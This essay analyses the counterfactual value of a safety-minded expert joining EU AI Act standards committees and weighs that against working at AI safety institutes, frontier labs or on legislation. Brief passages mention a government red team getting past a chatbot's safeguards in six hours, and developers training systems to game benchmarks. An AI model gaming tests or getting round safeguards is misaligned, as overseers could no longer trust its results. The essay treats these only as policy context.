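A delegate with a lower acceptance rate can have more influence on a standard. Suppose Bram proposes 20 corrections and the group accepts 16, but colleagues would have made 14 of those without him. Chiara proposes 20 new safety tests and the group accepts five, only one of which anyone else would have suggested. Bram's acceptance rate is 80 per cent and Chiara's is 25 per cent, but Chiara has added four changes that would not otherwise have been made, and Bram has added two.

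### A study that would measure one extra delegate

The simplest study would compare drafts before and after a funded expert joins. Drafts usually improve with time, so it would also need similar drafts that no funded expert had joined:

effect = (improvement in drafts with a funded expert) − (improvement in drafts without one)

One weakness of this design is that experts may choose drafts that are already about to improve, although a funder could prevent this by assigning experts to drafts by lottery. The small sample is harder to fix, because there are only about ten requested AI Act drafts. Suppose five get an expert and five do not, and the share of gaps that a group repairs normally varies between drafts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The study would then have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 30 points or more, which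 one person is unlikely to achieve.

Randomly choosing the proposals instead of the drafts would give a much larger sample:

1. Before the expert joins, an independent panel reads the draft and lists the gaps it would like to see repaired.
2. A computer picks half of the gaps at random, and the expert proposes text for those only.
3. After publication, reviewers who do not know which half the expert worked on judge whether the standard repairs each gap.
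4. The researchers subtract the repair rate for the gaps the expert left alone from the rate for those the expert raised.

Suppose the final standards repair 35 per cent of the gaps that experts raised and 20 per cent of those they did not raise. The effect of raising a gap is then 15 percentage points, or three extra repairs for every 20 gaps raised. The 20 per cent is the rate at which the committee would have repaired gaps anyway, and none of the existing research provides this figure.

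The same numbers give an estimate of *n*. If a proposal has the same chance of success whoever makes it, 35 per cent is *a* × *s*, the chance that the group adopts a change and that it survives to the final text. The rate for the other gaps is (1 − *n*) × *a* × *s*, so:

n = 1 − 20/35 = 43%

To have the same 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size, a study would need about 135 gaps in each half. Ten drafts with 27 gaps each would be enough if the outcomes were independent, but related gaps often succeed or fail together, so a real study would need more.

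Asking a safety-minded expert to ignore a serious gap would be hard to justify. The study could exclude the most dangerous gaps, or the expert could raise half the gaps in the working draft and the other half at the enquiry. The delayed half would then show only what colleagues notice before the enquiry. The study would underestimate the expert's influence if raising one gap alerted colleagues to another on the list, and overestimate it if the expert's proposals took meeting time from gaps in the other half. It would also miss bad amendments that the expert helped to block, unless the panel listed good clauses that somebody might try to remove.

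A smaller experiment could repeat the "et al." test inside JTC 21. The secretariat could hide the country column from the editor for a random half of the comments and compare the proposed answers for the two halves. That would help to show whether technical reasoning or power decides what goes into a standard, a question Mattli and Büthe (2003) asked about the international system in *Setting International Standards*.

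Access to records is the main obstacle to all of these studies. Simcoe and Waguespack could examine failed proposals because the IETF's review is open and its email archives are public. JTC 21's equivalent records are confidential, so researchers would need permission from CEN and CENELEC and would have to protect the experts' identities.

Funders could start with a cheaper option, which is to require every fellow to record each proposal before the group decides on it, note whether anybody else has raised the same point, and add the result later. A complete set of these records would include the failures that are missing from success stories like Marečková's. It would still rely on the fellows' judgement of what others would have done, but they would make that judgement before knowing whether the group had accepted their proposal.

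## From a changed clause to a change in what developers do

Even a well-designed study of repaired gaps would count changes to a document, not accidents prevented. For a clause to prevent harm, companies have to follow it and then build, test or monitor their systems differently. In the formula for one delegate, *e* covers everything that happens after a change reaches the final text. It has six parts:

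e = harm at stake × coverage × use × remaining relevance × change in behaviour × effectiveness

- Harm at stake is the expected serious harm from the kind of failure the clause addresses.
- Coverage is the share of that harm that comes from systems within the standard's scope.
- Use is the share of the covered harm that comes from providers who follow the standard.
- Remaining relevance is the share of the clause's usefulness that is left when the legal duties begin.
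- Change in behaviour is the share of those providers who would have done less without the clause.
- Effectiveness is the share of harm that their new behaviour prevents.

The last five are discounts, and if each were 50 per cent, the clause would prevent about 3 per cent of the harm at stake. The Commission's assessment comes before them and is part of *s*, the chance that a change survives to the final text.

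### The Commission as a filter

The Commission can undo a delegate's gain by refusing to cite a standard until the committee changes it. It can also make the delegate unnecessary by catching a weak text that nobody in the committee challenged. Let v be the value of a good clause, k the chance that it passes the assessment once it is in the draft, and q the chance that the Commission would have obtained an equivalent clause without the delegate:

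delegate's gain = (k − q) × v

If a draft leaves out something the Act plainly requires, k might be 95 per cent and q 70 per cent, so the delegate who repairs it adds only a quarter of v. For a better test method that the Act does not require, k might be 80 per cent and q 5 per cent, so the delegate adds three-quarters of v. These figures are illustrative. Including q here would double-count the officials if the estimate of *n*, the chance that nobody else would raise the point, already accounts for them.

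The clearest example of the filter is ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission ruled unsuitable because of its concept of risk and its overall objective. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. By May 2024 the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the Act, had indicated that the standard was not fully aligned with the final law, according to Smith.

The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's in-house science service, explains how international AI standards and the Act differ on risk. The standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A company that screens job applications with AI might risk a lawsuit or a poor hire, while an applicant risks being unfairly rejected, which may cost the company nothing.

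The Commission cited the European replacement (EN 18286) 29 months after the AI Office's warning. A delegate who had corrected the concept of risk in SC 42 might have saved some of that time, although the standard's overall objective would still have been a problem. The delegate would not have changed the concept of risk in EU law, because the Commission insisted on the right one. They would have had more effect outside the EU system, where companies use ISO/IEC 42001 as it stands, without a Commission check.

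The European Commission's review of the drafts in February 2025 gives a better idea of which flaws officials notice, because officials used the checklist they planned to use for the final assessment. They reported problems of detail, scope and fit, which a careful reader who knows the law can find. It takes more specialised experience to see that a robustness test misses the most dangerous failures. The AI Office has technical staff and can call on the Joint Research Centre, so it may catch some of these flaws, but a delegate who has run such tests is still harder to replace than one who only knows the law.

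The checklist can also work against a safety-minded delegate. Under its criteria, a standard should not interpret the law, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the provider's competence or resources. A clause requiring every provider to employ three qualified safety testers would probably fail, while one stating which attacks the system must withstand has a better chance. The second criterion cannot be absolute, since the Commission cited EN 18286, which is all about how a provider organises its work, but in that case the Act itself requires a quality management system.

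One refusal and one citation are too few to estimate how often a delegate's changes survive, and the odds may also shift. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules that would clarify when it can issue common specifications in place of standards that are not ready. If legislators agree, the Commission will be able to bypass a committee more easily, and a clause won inside that committee will be worth less.

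### Systems inside and outside the scope

The JRC notes that the Commission's request covers only high-risk systems and excludes the Act's duties for general-purpose models. In *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben (2025), describes this as a division between two ends of a supply chain. The Code of Practice applies near the beginning, to the companies that develop general-purpose models, and the standards apply near the end, when a provider offers any kind of AI for a high-risk use. National standards bodies decide on the standards, and the AI Office decides on the Code.

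The Code therefore covers much of what worries people about the most capable models. One of its commitments requires developers to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks the most serious risks. Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). JTC 21 has no clause that a delegate could amend to get a frontier lab to give its safety team more computing power.

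Standards for general-purpose models may come later. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. Someone who joins JTC 21 now mainly to work on these standards could wait more than three years for the first draft.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software, fall partly inside the scope. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the two are regulated separately. The model comes under the rules for general-purpose models, and the agent comes under the high-risk rules only if its use is high-risk, as ranking job candidates is. For an agent that writes code and deploys it to a company's servers, the paper lists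 the AI Act's transparency rules, a separate law on the cybersecurity of products, and the JTC 21 cybersecurity draft, which flags open-ended code execution as a risk. The paper does not mark this use as high-risk, though, so a clause on agents in the JTC 21 drafts would support no legal duty for many of the agents that can do the most on a computer.

Nannini and colleagues add that the risk management draft requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a non-profit, which concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. Nannini's co-author James Gealy co-leads the risk management project, so the group knows the drafts well but is not neutral about them.

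The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), reduced coverage slightly. They narrow the definition of a "safety component", which is one way AI inside a product can count as high-risk. A system that only assists users or improves a product's performance does not qualify. The amendments also extend a simplified way of meeting the quality management duty from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones, so fewer providers need everything in EN 18286.

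SC 42 has no such limit on its scope. ISO/IEC 42119-8, the document on benchmarking and red teaming that Gealy edits, directly covers large language models. Another project, ISO/IEC 23282, covers the evaluation of systems that process human language, and Nannini and colleagues list its European draft among the documents supporting the AI Act standards. Neither can by itself create a legal duty for a frontier developer. A sound test method could still be useful if the Commission later asks for standards on general-purpose models, because European committees prefer to adopt international texts where they fit. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 makes adoption seem less likely, but a test method depends less on legal concepts than a management standard does.

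### Following the standard, or leaving it

Providers do not have to follow a harmonised standard, so a stricter clause might drive some of them away.

Suppose that 80 of 100 providers follow a standard and each prevents 10 units of harm. A new clause raises this to 11 units, but ten providers leave because of the cost. If providers outside the standard prevent no harm, the total falls from 800 units to 770. But providers outside the standard still have to obey the law. If each of them prevents 5 units by other means, the total rises from 900 to 920. The clause is then worth having, although it adds 20 units rather than the 80 it would have added if everyone had stayed.

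The legal advantage of following a cited standard should keep most providers from abandoning it over a single clause. They are more likely to abandon it when many expensive clauses accumulate, because a company weighs the cost of the whole standard against the cost of defending its own method.

### Text written now, duties from December 2027

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review. The dates now in force, which European Parliament Research also gives, are:

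| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as AI for hiring, education or law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A clause drafted in January 2026 therefore supports a legal duty that begins about 23 months later at the earliest. Some providers will follow the clause sooner because they need time to prepare, but nobody can penalise the others for waiting.

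The cybersecurity draft shows how text can become outdated in the meantime. Nannini and colleagues report that researchers published systematic lists of attacks on AI agents after the experts had completed their drafting cycle, and that the working documents of January 2026 did not reflect them. The draft was still in development in July, so a delegate may have had time to add this research, but attackers will have found other methods by December 2027.

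If a fixed list of attacks loses half its usefulness each year, 26 per cent is left after 23 months. A delegate can avoid most of this loss by replacing the list with a clause that requires providers to update their tests from current research. Bisconti and Galisai recommend something similar, a library of simulated threats that providers refresh periodically. But this gives providers more freedom to choose easy tests, so the clause also needs criteria for what the library must contain.

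Legislators expected standards writers to revise their texts as the state of the art changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, but revision is slow. The Brussels Times reports that setting a European standard takes six years on average, which the Commission wants to cut to four. EN 18286 took much less time, but a delegate should still assume that a mistake in a first edition will last for several years.

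### Tests compared with paperwork

Suppose the working group is choosing between two versions of Anna's clause on updates:

- "The provider shall document its approach to testing updates."
- "The provider shall run the tests in Annex C on each update, and shall not release it if the failure rate exceeds the limit in the risk management plan."

A provider that never tests its updates could satisfy the first version by documenting that it doesn't. The second version can stop a release, though the provider sets the limit in its own plan because a general standard cannot set one number for every sector. An auditor can still check whether the provider kept to that limit.

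Writing a good test is much harder than asking for a document. Suppose the old version of a system fails 20 of 1,000 test cases and the update fails 30. The update failed 50 per cent more cases, but if the two versions were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15 per cent of the time. With 10,000 cases and the same failure rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 tries. If Annex C does not say how many cases to run, a provider can comply with a test too small to detect the problem.

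AI systems can also give different answers to the same question, which makes it hard for a second laboratory to repeat a result exactly. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards should require the measured property to remain stable within stated limits, rather than requiring identical answers. Laboratories would report how much their results vary between runs and on different hardware. A delegate who can write such a protocol adds something that a general policy expert could see was missing but could not supply.

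Tests also have weaknesses. Developers may train a system to pass a known benchmark, and Bisconti and Galisai warn that benchmarks often reward superficial patterns. Documentation can prevent harm indirectly. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, investigators need a log of which tools it used and what instructions it gave them. Without it, the provider may not find the fault before it causes another error. Specific logging requirements are therefore more useful than a general duty to describe a process, even though neither makes a provider pass a test before release.

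The JRC expects the risk management standard to require evidence that safeguards work, from tests with suitable metrics and thresholds. This helps a delegate who wants tests, since a draft full of general descriptions may not meet the Commission's expectations. It also slightly reduces the delegate's counterfactual value, because officials will be asking for the same thing.

### Do standards move the leading developers?

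A sceptic could doubt that even a clear, current and widely followed clause matters for the most serious risks. Consensus standards need the agreement of companies that will have to comply, so their requirements tend to stay close to what most of those companies can already do. The leading developers probably already do more than that. If so, a standard raises the minimum for weaker companies without changing the most capable systems.

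The strength of this objection depends on where serious harm comes from. Suppose a clause reduces harm from ordinary providers by 20 per cent and has no effect on the leading developers. The clause prevents 18 per cent of the total harm if the leaders account for 10 per cent of it, but only 2 per cent if they account for 90 per cent. The objection therefore matters little to a delegate concerned with unfair hiring software, but it is a serious one for a delegate concerned with losing control of a frontier model.

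The standards could still reach model developers through their customers. The JRC says they should apply to high-risk systems that include general-purpose models as components. A company that sells diagnostic software built on such a model might need test results that only the model's developer can provide, and it could refuse to buy without them. But a large developer can refuse to supply the results and tell customers not to use its model for high-risk purposes. One small customer would have little bargaining power, but if a standard made hundreds of customers ask for the same results, the developer might produce them once for everybody.

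Leading developers may also sell high-risk systems themselves. When the same corporate group develops the model and the system built on it, the Digital Omnibus generally puts the AI Office in charge of supervision. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. A developer with such an agent would have to solve that problem or stay out of the high-risk market, however advanced its other safety work.

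A minimum can also matter to a company that already exceeds it. Suppose a developer tests each update for four weeks, but a competitor starts releasing updates after one week. A standard that requires two weeks of testing doesn't change the developer's testing today, but it limits how far the developer can cut back. The delegate's contribution would be insurance against later cuts, and estimating it from a survey of current practice would wrongly give zero.

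Pressure from customers and the limit on cutting back are good reasons to think that standards have some effect on leading developers. But they give a JTC 21 delegate little influence over how a laboratory trains a model or uses it internally, because the requested standards cover systems that providers put on the market or into service for high-risk uses. For someone mainly concerned with what happens inside the laboratory, the coverage discount should be severe.

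### How an extra delegate could make things worse

Delay is the most likely form of harm. Hallensleben lists several causes of time pressure, including stakeholders who put their own interests above timely consensus, and also mentions attempts to renegotiate the Act through standards. That could describe a company trying to weaken a duty or, equally, a safety-minded delegate who keeps proposing duties that legislators left out.

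Suppose a standard prevents 100 units of harm a year once the legal duties apply, and remains in use for five years. A four-week delay after the duties take effect would allow about 8 units of harm, so a clause that causes the delay has to improve the standard by at least 1.5 per cent to make up for it. A sound test requirement might easily do this, but a dispute over a definition would not if providers would apply either version in the same way. A delay before December 2027 does less direct harm, because the duties do not yet apply. It could still do harm indirectly, because late standards already helped to justify one postponement, and another round of late drafts could strengthen the case for a second.

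A delegate can also win a requirement that does not work. Bisconti and Galisai warn that demanding complete control over all training data would block legitimate development, because many providers use data from third parties. They also warn that repeating a full evaluation after every change can be prohibitively expensive, an objection that applies to Anna's original clause. If the tests take two weeks, a provider that finds a security hole would have to leave users exposed while it tests the fix. Anna could avoid this by letting providers release urgent fixes first and test them immediately after, and by stating which smaller changes need only monitoring.

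The JRC calls an excessive number of requirements "highly counterproductive", especially when they are abstract or open. A provider might spend its safety budget on documents for forty vague clauses and have nothing left for a test that would have found a fault. A badly designed test can be worse than none, because a provider that passes it gains both false confidence and legal protection.

Finally, a delegate may lend credibility to a weak standard. Hallensleben says standardisation produces both the visible documents and a consensus of "all relevant stakeholders" that gives them legitimacy. A safety-minded delegate contributes to that consensus even if the group rejects every proposal they make. When CEN-CENELEC announced the approval of EN 18286, it mentioned that ANEC's experts had contributed from the beginning. The announcement of a weak standard could include a similar sentence, though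 this is no evidence that EN 18286 is weak.

Confidentiality makes this harder to correct, because a delegate must not reveal what happened in the working group, whereas an outside critic can freely attack a published draft. Adding one more name to about 200 experts probably has a small effect, and the Commission can cite the standard whether or not that person attends. The effect would be larger if the name belonged to the only organisation known for work on severe AI risks. Such an organisation can limit the damage by submitting its objections to the public enquiry, where it can also publish them, and by asking a national delegation to have its opposition recorded before the committee moves on.

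## Opportunity cost: an AI safety institute, a frontier lab or legislation instead

A delegate who avoids all of these harms still gives up a year that they could have spent on other work. For people who work on AI safety, the main alternatives are testing models at a government institute, working in a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable models) and helping to write laws. These employers recruit from much the same pool. GovAI, a research centre that trains people for AI policy, says in its 2025 annual report that alumni of its programmes went that year to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places.

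An alternative job needs the same discount for replaceability as a committee seat. Suppose Anna could prevent 10 units of harm in a year at a lab, but the runner-up for the post would have prevented 9. By taking the post, she prevents 1 additional unit, plus whatever the runner-up prevents elsewhere. If she could instead spend the year in JTC 21 and prevent 2 units that nobody else would have prevented, she does more good there as long as the runner-up would prevent less than 1 unit elsewhere.

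The table gives a rough judgement of each option on five points.

| | Standards committee | AI safety institute | Frontier lab | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceability | Low in neglected working groups, high for obvious corrections | Moderate, because many qualified people can earn far more elsewhere | High for most posts, low for exceptional researchers | High for the post itself, lower for knowledge of AI |
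| Decisions it touches | Clauses for high-risk systems | Companies' fixes and governments' view of the risks | Training, internal use and release | Who has duties and who enforces them |
| First effect | December 2027 for most AI Act duties | Days or weeks | Days or months | Usually years |
| How long it lasts | Until the next edition, often five years | Until the next model, longer for tools | Until managers change the rule | Until legislators amend the law |
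| Skills and standing | Procedure and wording that an auditor can check | Model testing and contacts in government | Technical depth and inside knowledge | Legal drafting and political contacts |

### Testing models for the British government

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, tests advanced models, often before their release, and shares its findings with companies and ministers. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. For someone who can test models, working there is a strong alternative to joining a standards committee, mainly because the work has an effect quickly.

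The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It released its findings six days later. The article also reports that the institute's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team shares such results with the companies, which then try to fix the problem. A delegate who got a test clause into a draft AI Act standard that April would have to wait at least 19 months for the related legal duty to apply.

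Good testers are fairly hard to replace. Below the senior leaders, staff earn up to £145,000 a year, and according to the same article many have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Even the top posts pay less than that, with the AI Security Institute's advertisement *Chief Research Officer* offering £230,000 to £240,000. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says the institute's candidates are among the most heavily recruited people in their fields. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* adds that name-blind recruitment can make rare technical skills harder to spot, and that the institute has tried a faster hiring route called "class approvals".

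The main difficulty for an applicant may be finding an open post. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute listed eight vacancies, and at least four of them only invited expressions of interest. More vacancies should follow, because the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Some posts are temporary, such as the 24-month appointment of a head of testing listed in the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025). That could suit someone who wants to learn to test models before joining a committee.

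The best argument against the institute is that its access to models depends on goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days. The next gap could be longer. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the institute loses access for a whole year, and half of a tester's value depends on access, the tester's expected value falls by 10 per cent. That isn't enough to make a committee seat the better choice for most good testers.

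The institute's researchers also have less access than a lab's staff. They do not learn how companies train their leading models, and the institute keeps much of its research private. Tests also cannot prove that a model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the institute's 2024 statement that evaluations could not yet serve as certification. A clause in a standard that relies on the same tests has the same weakness.

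Most test results matter only until the company replaces the model, but testing tools stay useful for longer. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the institute's free software for running tests. An engineer who improves Inspect could change the way many organisations test models without having to win a standards ballot.

### Guidance that competes with standards

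Institutes also write documents that serve some of the same purposes as a standard. In July 2026 an international network of institutes, whose members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, completed its first guidance on best practice. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how outside evaluators can choose benchmarks, make results comparable and elicit a model's full capabilities. A provider that follows this guidance gains no presumption of conformity, but the network can revise it without an enquiry or a formal vote.

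For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts who write AI standards, use them or work on rival documents. The interviewees said that few organisations adopt international AI standards, partly because institutes and industry groups publish guidance on the same subjects. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should deal with well-established problems, leave new technical ones to faster institutions and form partnerships with those institutions.

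Their case study was bias in large language models, and they do not claim it represents all AI. Low adoption is also more of a problem for SC 42 than for JTC 21, whose cited standards have legal force. Still, their advice is sensible for someone with a new, unproven test, who will probably achieve more by trying it at an institute first and taking it to a committee once others can repeat the results.

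*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reaches a similar view by comparing groups of countries. It rates a group as broad as SC 42 high for legitimacy but low for expertise and adaptability. It gives a smaller group of like-minded countries the opposite ratings and suggests using such a group for safety thresholds for frontier models. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they fit the slow progress of the AI Act drafts.

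The paper described the institutes' work on standards as fairly limited in August 2024, but it has grown since then. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists SC 42 among the bodies the British institute contributes to. The department that runs the institute also wrote a code of practice on AI cybersecurity, and the AI Standards Hub reported that a draft European standard on securing AI, EN 304223, was consistent with it. The Hub ran a session to help people comment on that draft, which would have taken a participant very little time. Someone at the institute may therefore be able to do standards work as part of the job.

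### The American centre

The US counterpart is much weaker. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A November 2026 Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at about $15 million by including part of a government loan, and reports that the center has less than a third as many staff as the British institute.

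Because the centre is small, each person matters more inside it. Transformer reports that many people consider the centre's technical staff some of the best in Washington. But neither federal agencies nor AI companies have to act on its findings, and it played only a marginal part in the government's decision to impose export controls on Mythos. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. When OpenAI and Anthropic described their new models that year, they listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found but none from the American centre.

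The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to the company, according to Transformer. Lab experience normally helps people get government jobs, but it may have counted against this director. The next director resigned within months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

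The centre may soon gain influence. By November its officials were informally reporting to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politicians soften its findings, while others thought it could bring more attention and money. The value of joining now therefore depends on political change, and joining is more likely to be worthwhile for an American with good contacts in both parties than for a European test engineer.

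The centre does have a direct role in standards. In February its parent agency, NIST, announced the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which is meant to produce voluntary guidelines for AI agents and maintain American leadership on the subject in international standards bodies. An employee could help shape the first texts on agents, including their scope, before SC 42 takes them up.

### Inside a frontier lab

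A lab employee can influence decisions that no committee or institute reaches. They may see how the company trains a model, choose which dangerous capabilities it tests for, and argue for delaying a release. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all report testing for some dangerous capabilities and refer to these tests in their risk policies. An employee who persuades managers to lower the risk level at which the company must pause could affect the next release without going through a mirror committee or a vote.

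How much difference one more applicant makes depends on the gap between the person hired and the next best candidate. Labs rarely publish how many people apply for each safety post, but ten times as many applicants would make the person hired only slightly more replaceable. If ability follows a normal distribution, the average gap between the best and second-best applicant is 0.54 standard deviations with 10 applicants, 0.36 with 100 and about 0.3 with 1,000.

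Suppose a post attracts 100 people, and one standard deviation of ability is worth 30 per cent of an average employee's output. The best applicant would then outproduce the runner-up by about 11 per cent of an average employee's output. If the employer ranks applicants by interview, and interview results have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, the expected difference between the top two falls to about 5 per cent.

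This estimate is too low for exceptional people. A few researchers produce far more than their colleagues, which a normal distribution does not capture, and a lab may create a post for someone it particularly wants when it would otherwise hire no one. Someone whom several labs are trying to recruit should therefore count most of their output in a lab job as counterfactual, while someone who barely passes the interviews should count very little of it.

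A well-paid lab employee could also fund standards work. Someone who donates £200,000 a year could pay for two full-time standards experts at £100,000 each. But capable experts seem scarcer than grants, so the money helps most if it supports someone who already knows the subject but cannot afford to take part.

The most serious objection to lab work is that it may speed up the development of dangerous AI. Research that makes agents follow instructions more reliably also makes them easier to sell, and the income pays for training the next model. Suppose a safety employee prevents 5 units of harm but also enables the company to release its models two weeks earlier, and each week of lost preparation adds 1 unit of harm. The net benefit is 3 units. If the releases came six weeks earlier, the employee would cause a net harm of 1 unit.

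How far this objection applies depends on the work. Someone who looks for signs of deception in a finished model probably speeds up development less than someone who trains the model to complete longer tasks. If an equally good applicant would otherwise have done the same job, the benefit and the acceleration would both have happened anyway. The objection is therefore strongest for exceptional people, who also have the most to contribute. It would be weaker if governments limited the pace of development for all companies, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked them to do in September 2026.

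Internal rules can also disappear quickly, since a new manager or a rival's release can lead a company to drop a test that took a year to establish. The knowledge an employee gains lasts longer, and it could make them an unusually good delegate later. They should sell any shares in the company first, because a delegate who kept them would profit from the weak clauses they were supposed to oppose. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold an early investment in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest.

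### Writing the law

Legislators decide who has duties. A single phrase in a law can matter more than dozens of clauses in the standards beneath it, and may be drafted by very few people. Two members of the US House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, drafted the Great American AI Act, a bill with a wide range of AI provisions. A House member can employ at most 18 permanent staff, who cover every subject. Someone who understands AI could therefore greatly influence the text if they work for a member who is drafting a bill or win the trust of that member's aides.

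But a good draft may never become law. Transformer reports that an early version of the Great American AI Act, not yet introduced, would have overridden state laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept, which left it almost no chance of passing in that Congress. Only about 2% of bills introduced in Congress become law in their own right, though many more pass as parts of larger bills.

The text of a stalled bill can still be useful. The Great American AI Act's sponsors tried to pass some of its provisions separately. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that one part of the draft would have authorised $100 million for CAISI, close to what Obernolte says it needs each year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a smaller bill in June that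 would give the centre a basis in law. Some members wanted to add more money, but a procedural rule capped the amount at $20 million. An adviser who knew the rule could have spent the time on changes that were still possible.

California's recent law had a similar history. The governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. Scholefield and colleagues note that the bill would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, then wrote SB 53, a narrower one centred on transparency, and the governor signed it in September 2025.

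The chance that one bill passes is therefore too harsh a measure. Suppose a bill has a 2 per cent chance of becoming law. If it fails, there is a 20 per cent chance that part of its text returns in a later law, with 30 per cent of the original value. The expected value is then:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.08

Work on a bill is worth about 8 per cent of what success would bring, four times as much as the pass rate suggests, though the percentages for a failed bill are guesses. At 8 per cent, work on a law that would prevent 100 units of harm is worth more than work on a standards clause with a 30 per cent chance of preventing 10, provided that one person is responsible for more than three-eighths of the result. Few individual drafters can claim that much, so the choice depends heavily on how close they are to the people who control the wording.

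A law also limits what a later standard can do. As drafted, the Great American AI Act would have required frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. A standard could then have described how to carry out a thorough audit, but it could not have made a company act on the result. The Commission's request restricts JTC 21 in the same way.

SB 53 leaves more room for standards work. As enacted, it requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards. Developers do not have to adopt any particular standard, but an SC 42 delegate who improves a test method gives them a better one to cite and gives their critics something to ask about. SB 53 also makes lab work more durable, because the developer must comply with a promise that an employee gets into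 the published framework.

Legislative work can take years to have any effect, and even a finished law can be changed. The Digital Omnibus, for example, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The best time to take part is when legislators are about to make a decision, and in Europe the Commission's October 2026 proposal on standardisation is one such opportunity. A lawyer who helps set the conditions for common specifications might influence every future AI standard, including those JTC 21 has not yet started.

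### What employers say a hire is worth

Employer surveys are another way to compare jobs, but a 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours cannot be used to rank the options here, because only some of the organisations surveyed worked on AI and it did not cover standards committees. It asked leaders of organisations in the effective altruism community how much money would make them indifferent to losing a typical recent hire for three years. Some gave very large amounts, and the answers varied widely.

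The question also has two weaknesses as a measure of counterfactual value. Employers know how useful their staff are but have less idea what those people would have done elsewhere. And a leader who has just spent months recruiting someone may include the effort of recruiting a replacement in their answer. A better survey would ask convenors, institute managers and lab managers how much of their last hire's work would have happened within a year if that person had never applied. The answers would still be guesses, but they would address counterfactual value directly.

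### A committee seat for part of the week

Anna may not have to choose between these jobs at all. Most delegates do standards work alongside something else. Someone who follows every working group needs a full-time post, but someone who follows one draft does not. Suppose this takes four days a month for half the year, two days a month for the other half, and one five-day meeting:

(6 × 4 + 6 × 2 + 5) / 220 working days = 19%

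The opportunity cost is then about a fifth of a year in the main job. If Anna's job prevents 10 units of harm a year, joining the committee means she prevents 1.9 fewer units through that job. If she would have done a third of the reading and test design for her job anyway, the loss is about 1.3 units. It may be smaller still if she can give up routine tasks instead of her best work.

Standards work can clash with a delegate's main job. A tester who was away at a five-day comment meeting when Anthropic announced Mythos would have missed most of the British institute's work on it. Committees also reward regular attendance. A delegate with an unpredictable job could share the work with a colleague, with one reading the drafts and the other attending the meetings.

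A second job can also limit what a delegate is free to argue. Experts in a CEN-CENELEC working group are supposed to speak for themselves, but an employer who pays for their time can stop paying. A lab employee would find it hard to propose a test that the lab considers too expensive. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the American centre's explicit tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring US dominance of international AI standards. Its officials could still argue for accurate measurement, but probably not for a strict requirement that would mainly affect American companies.

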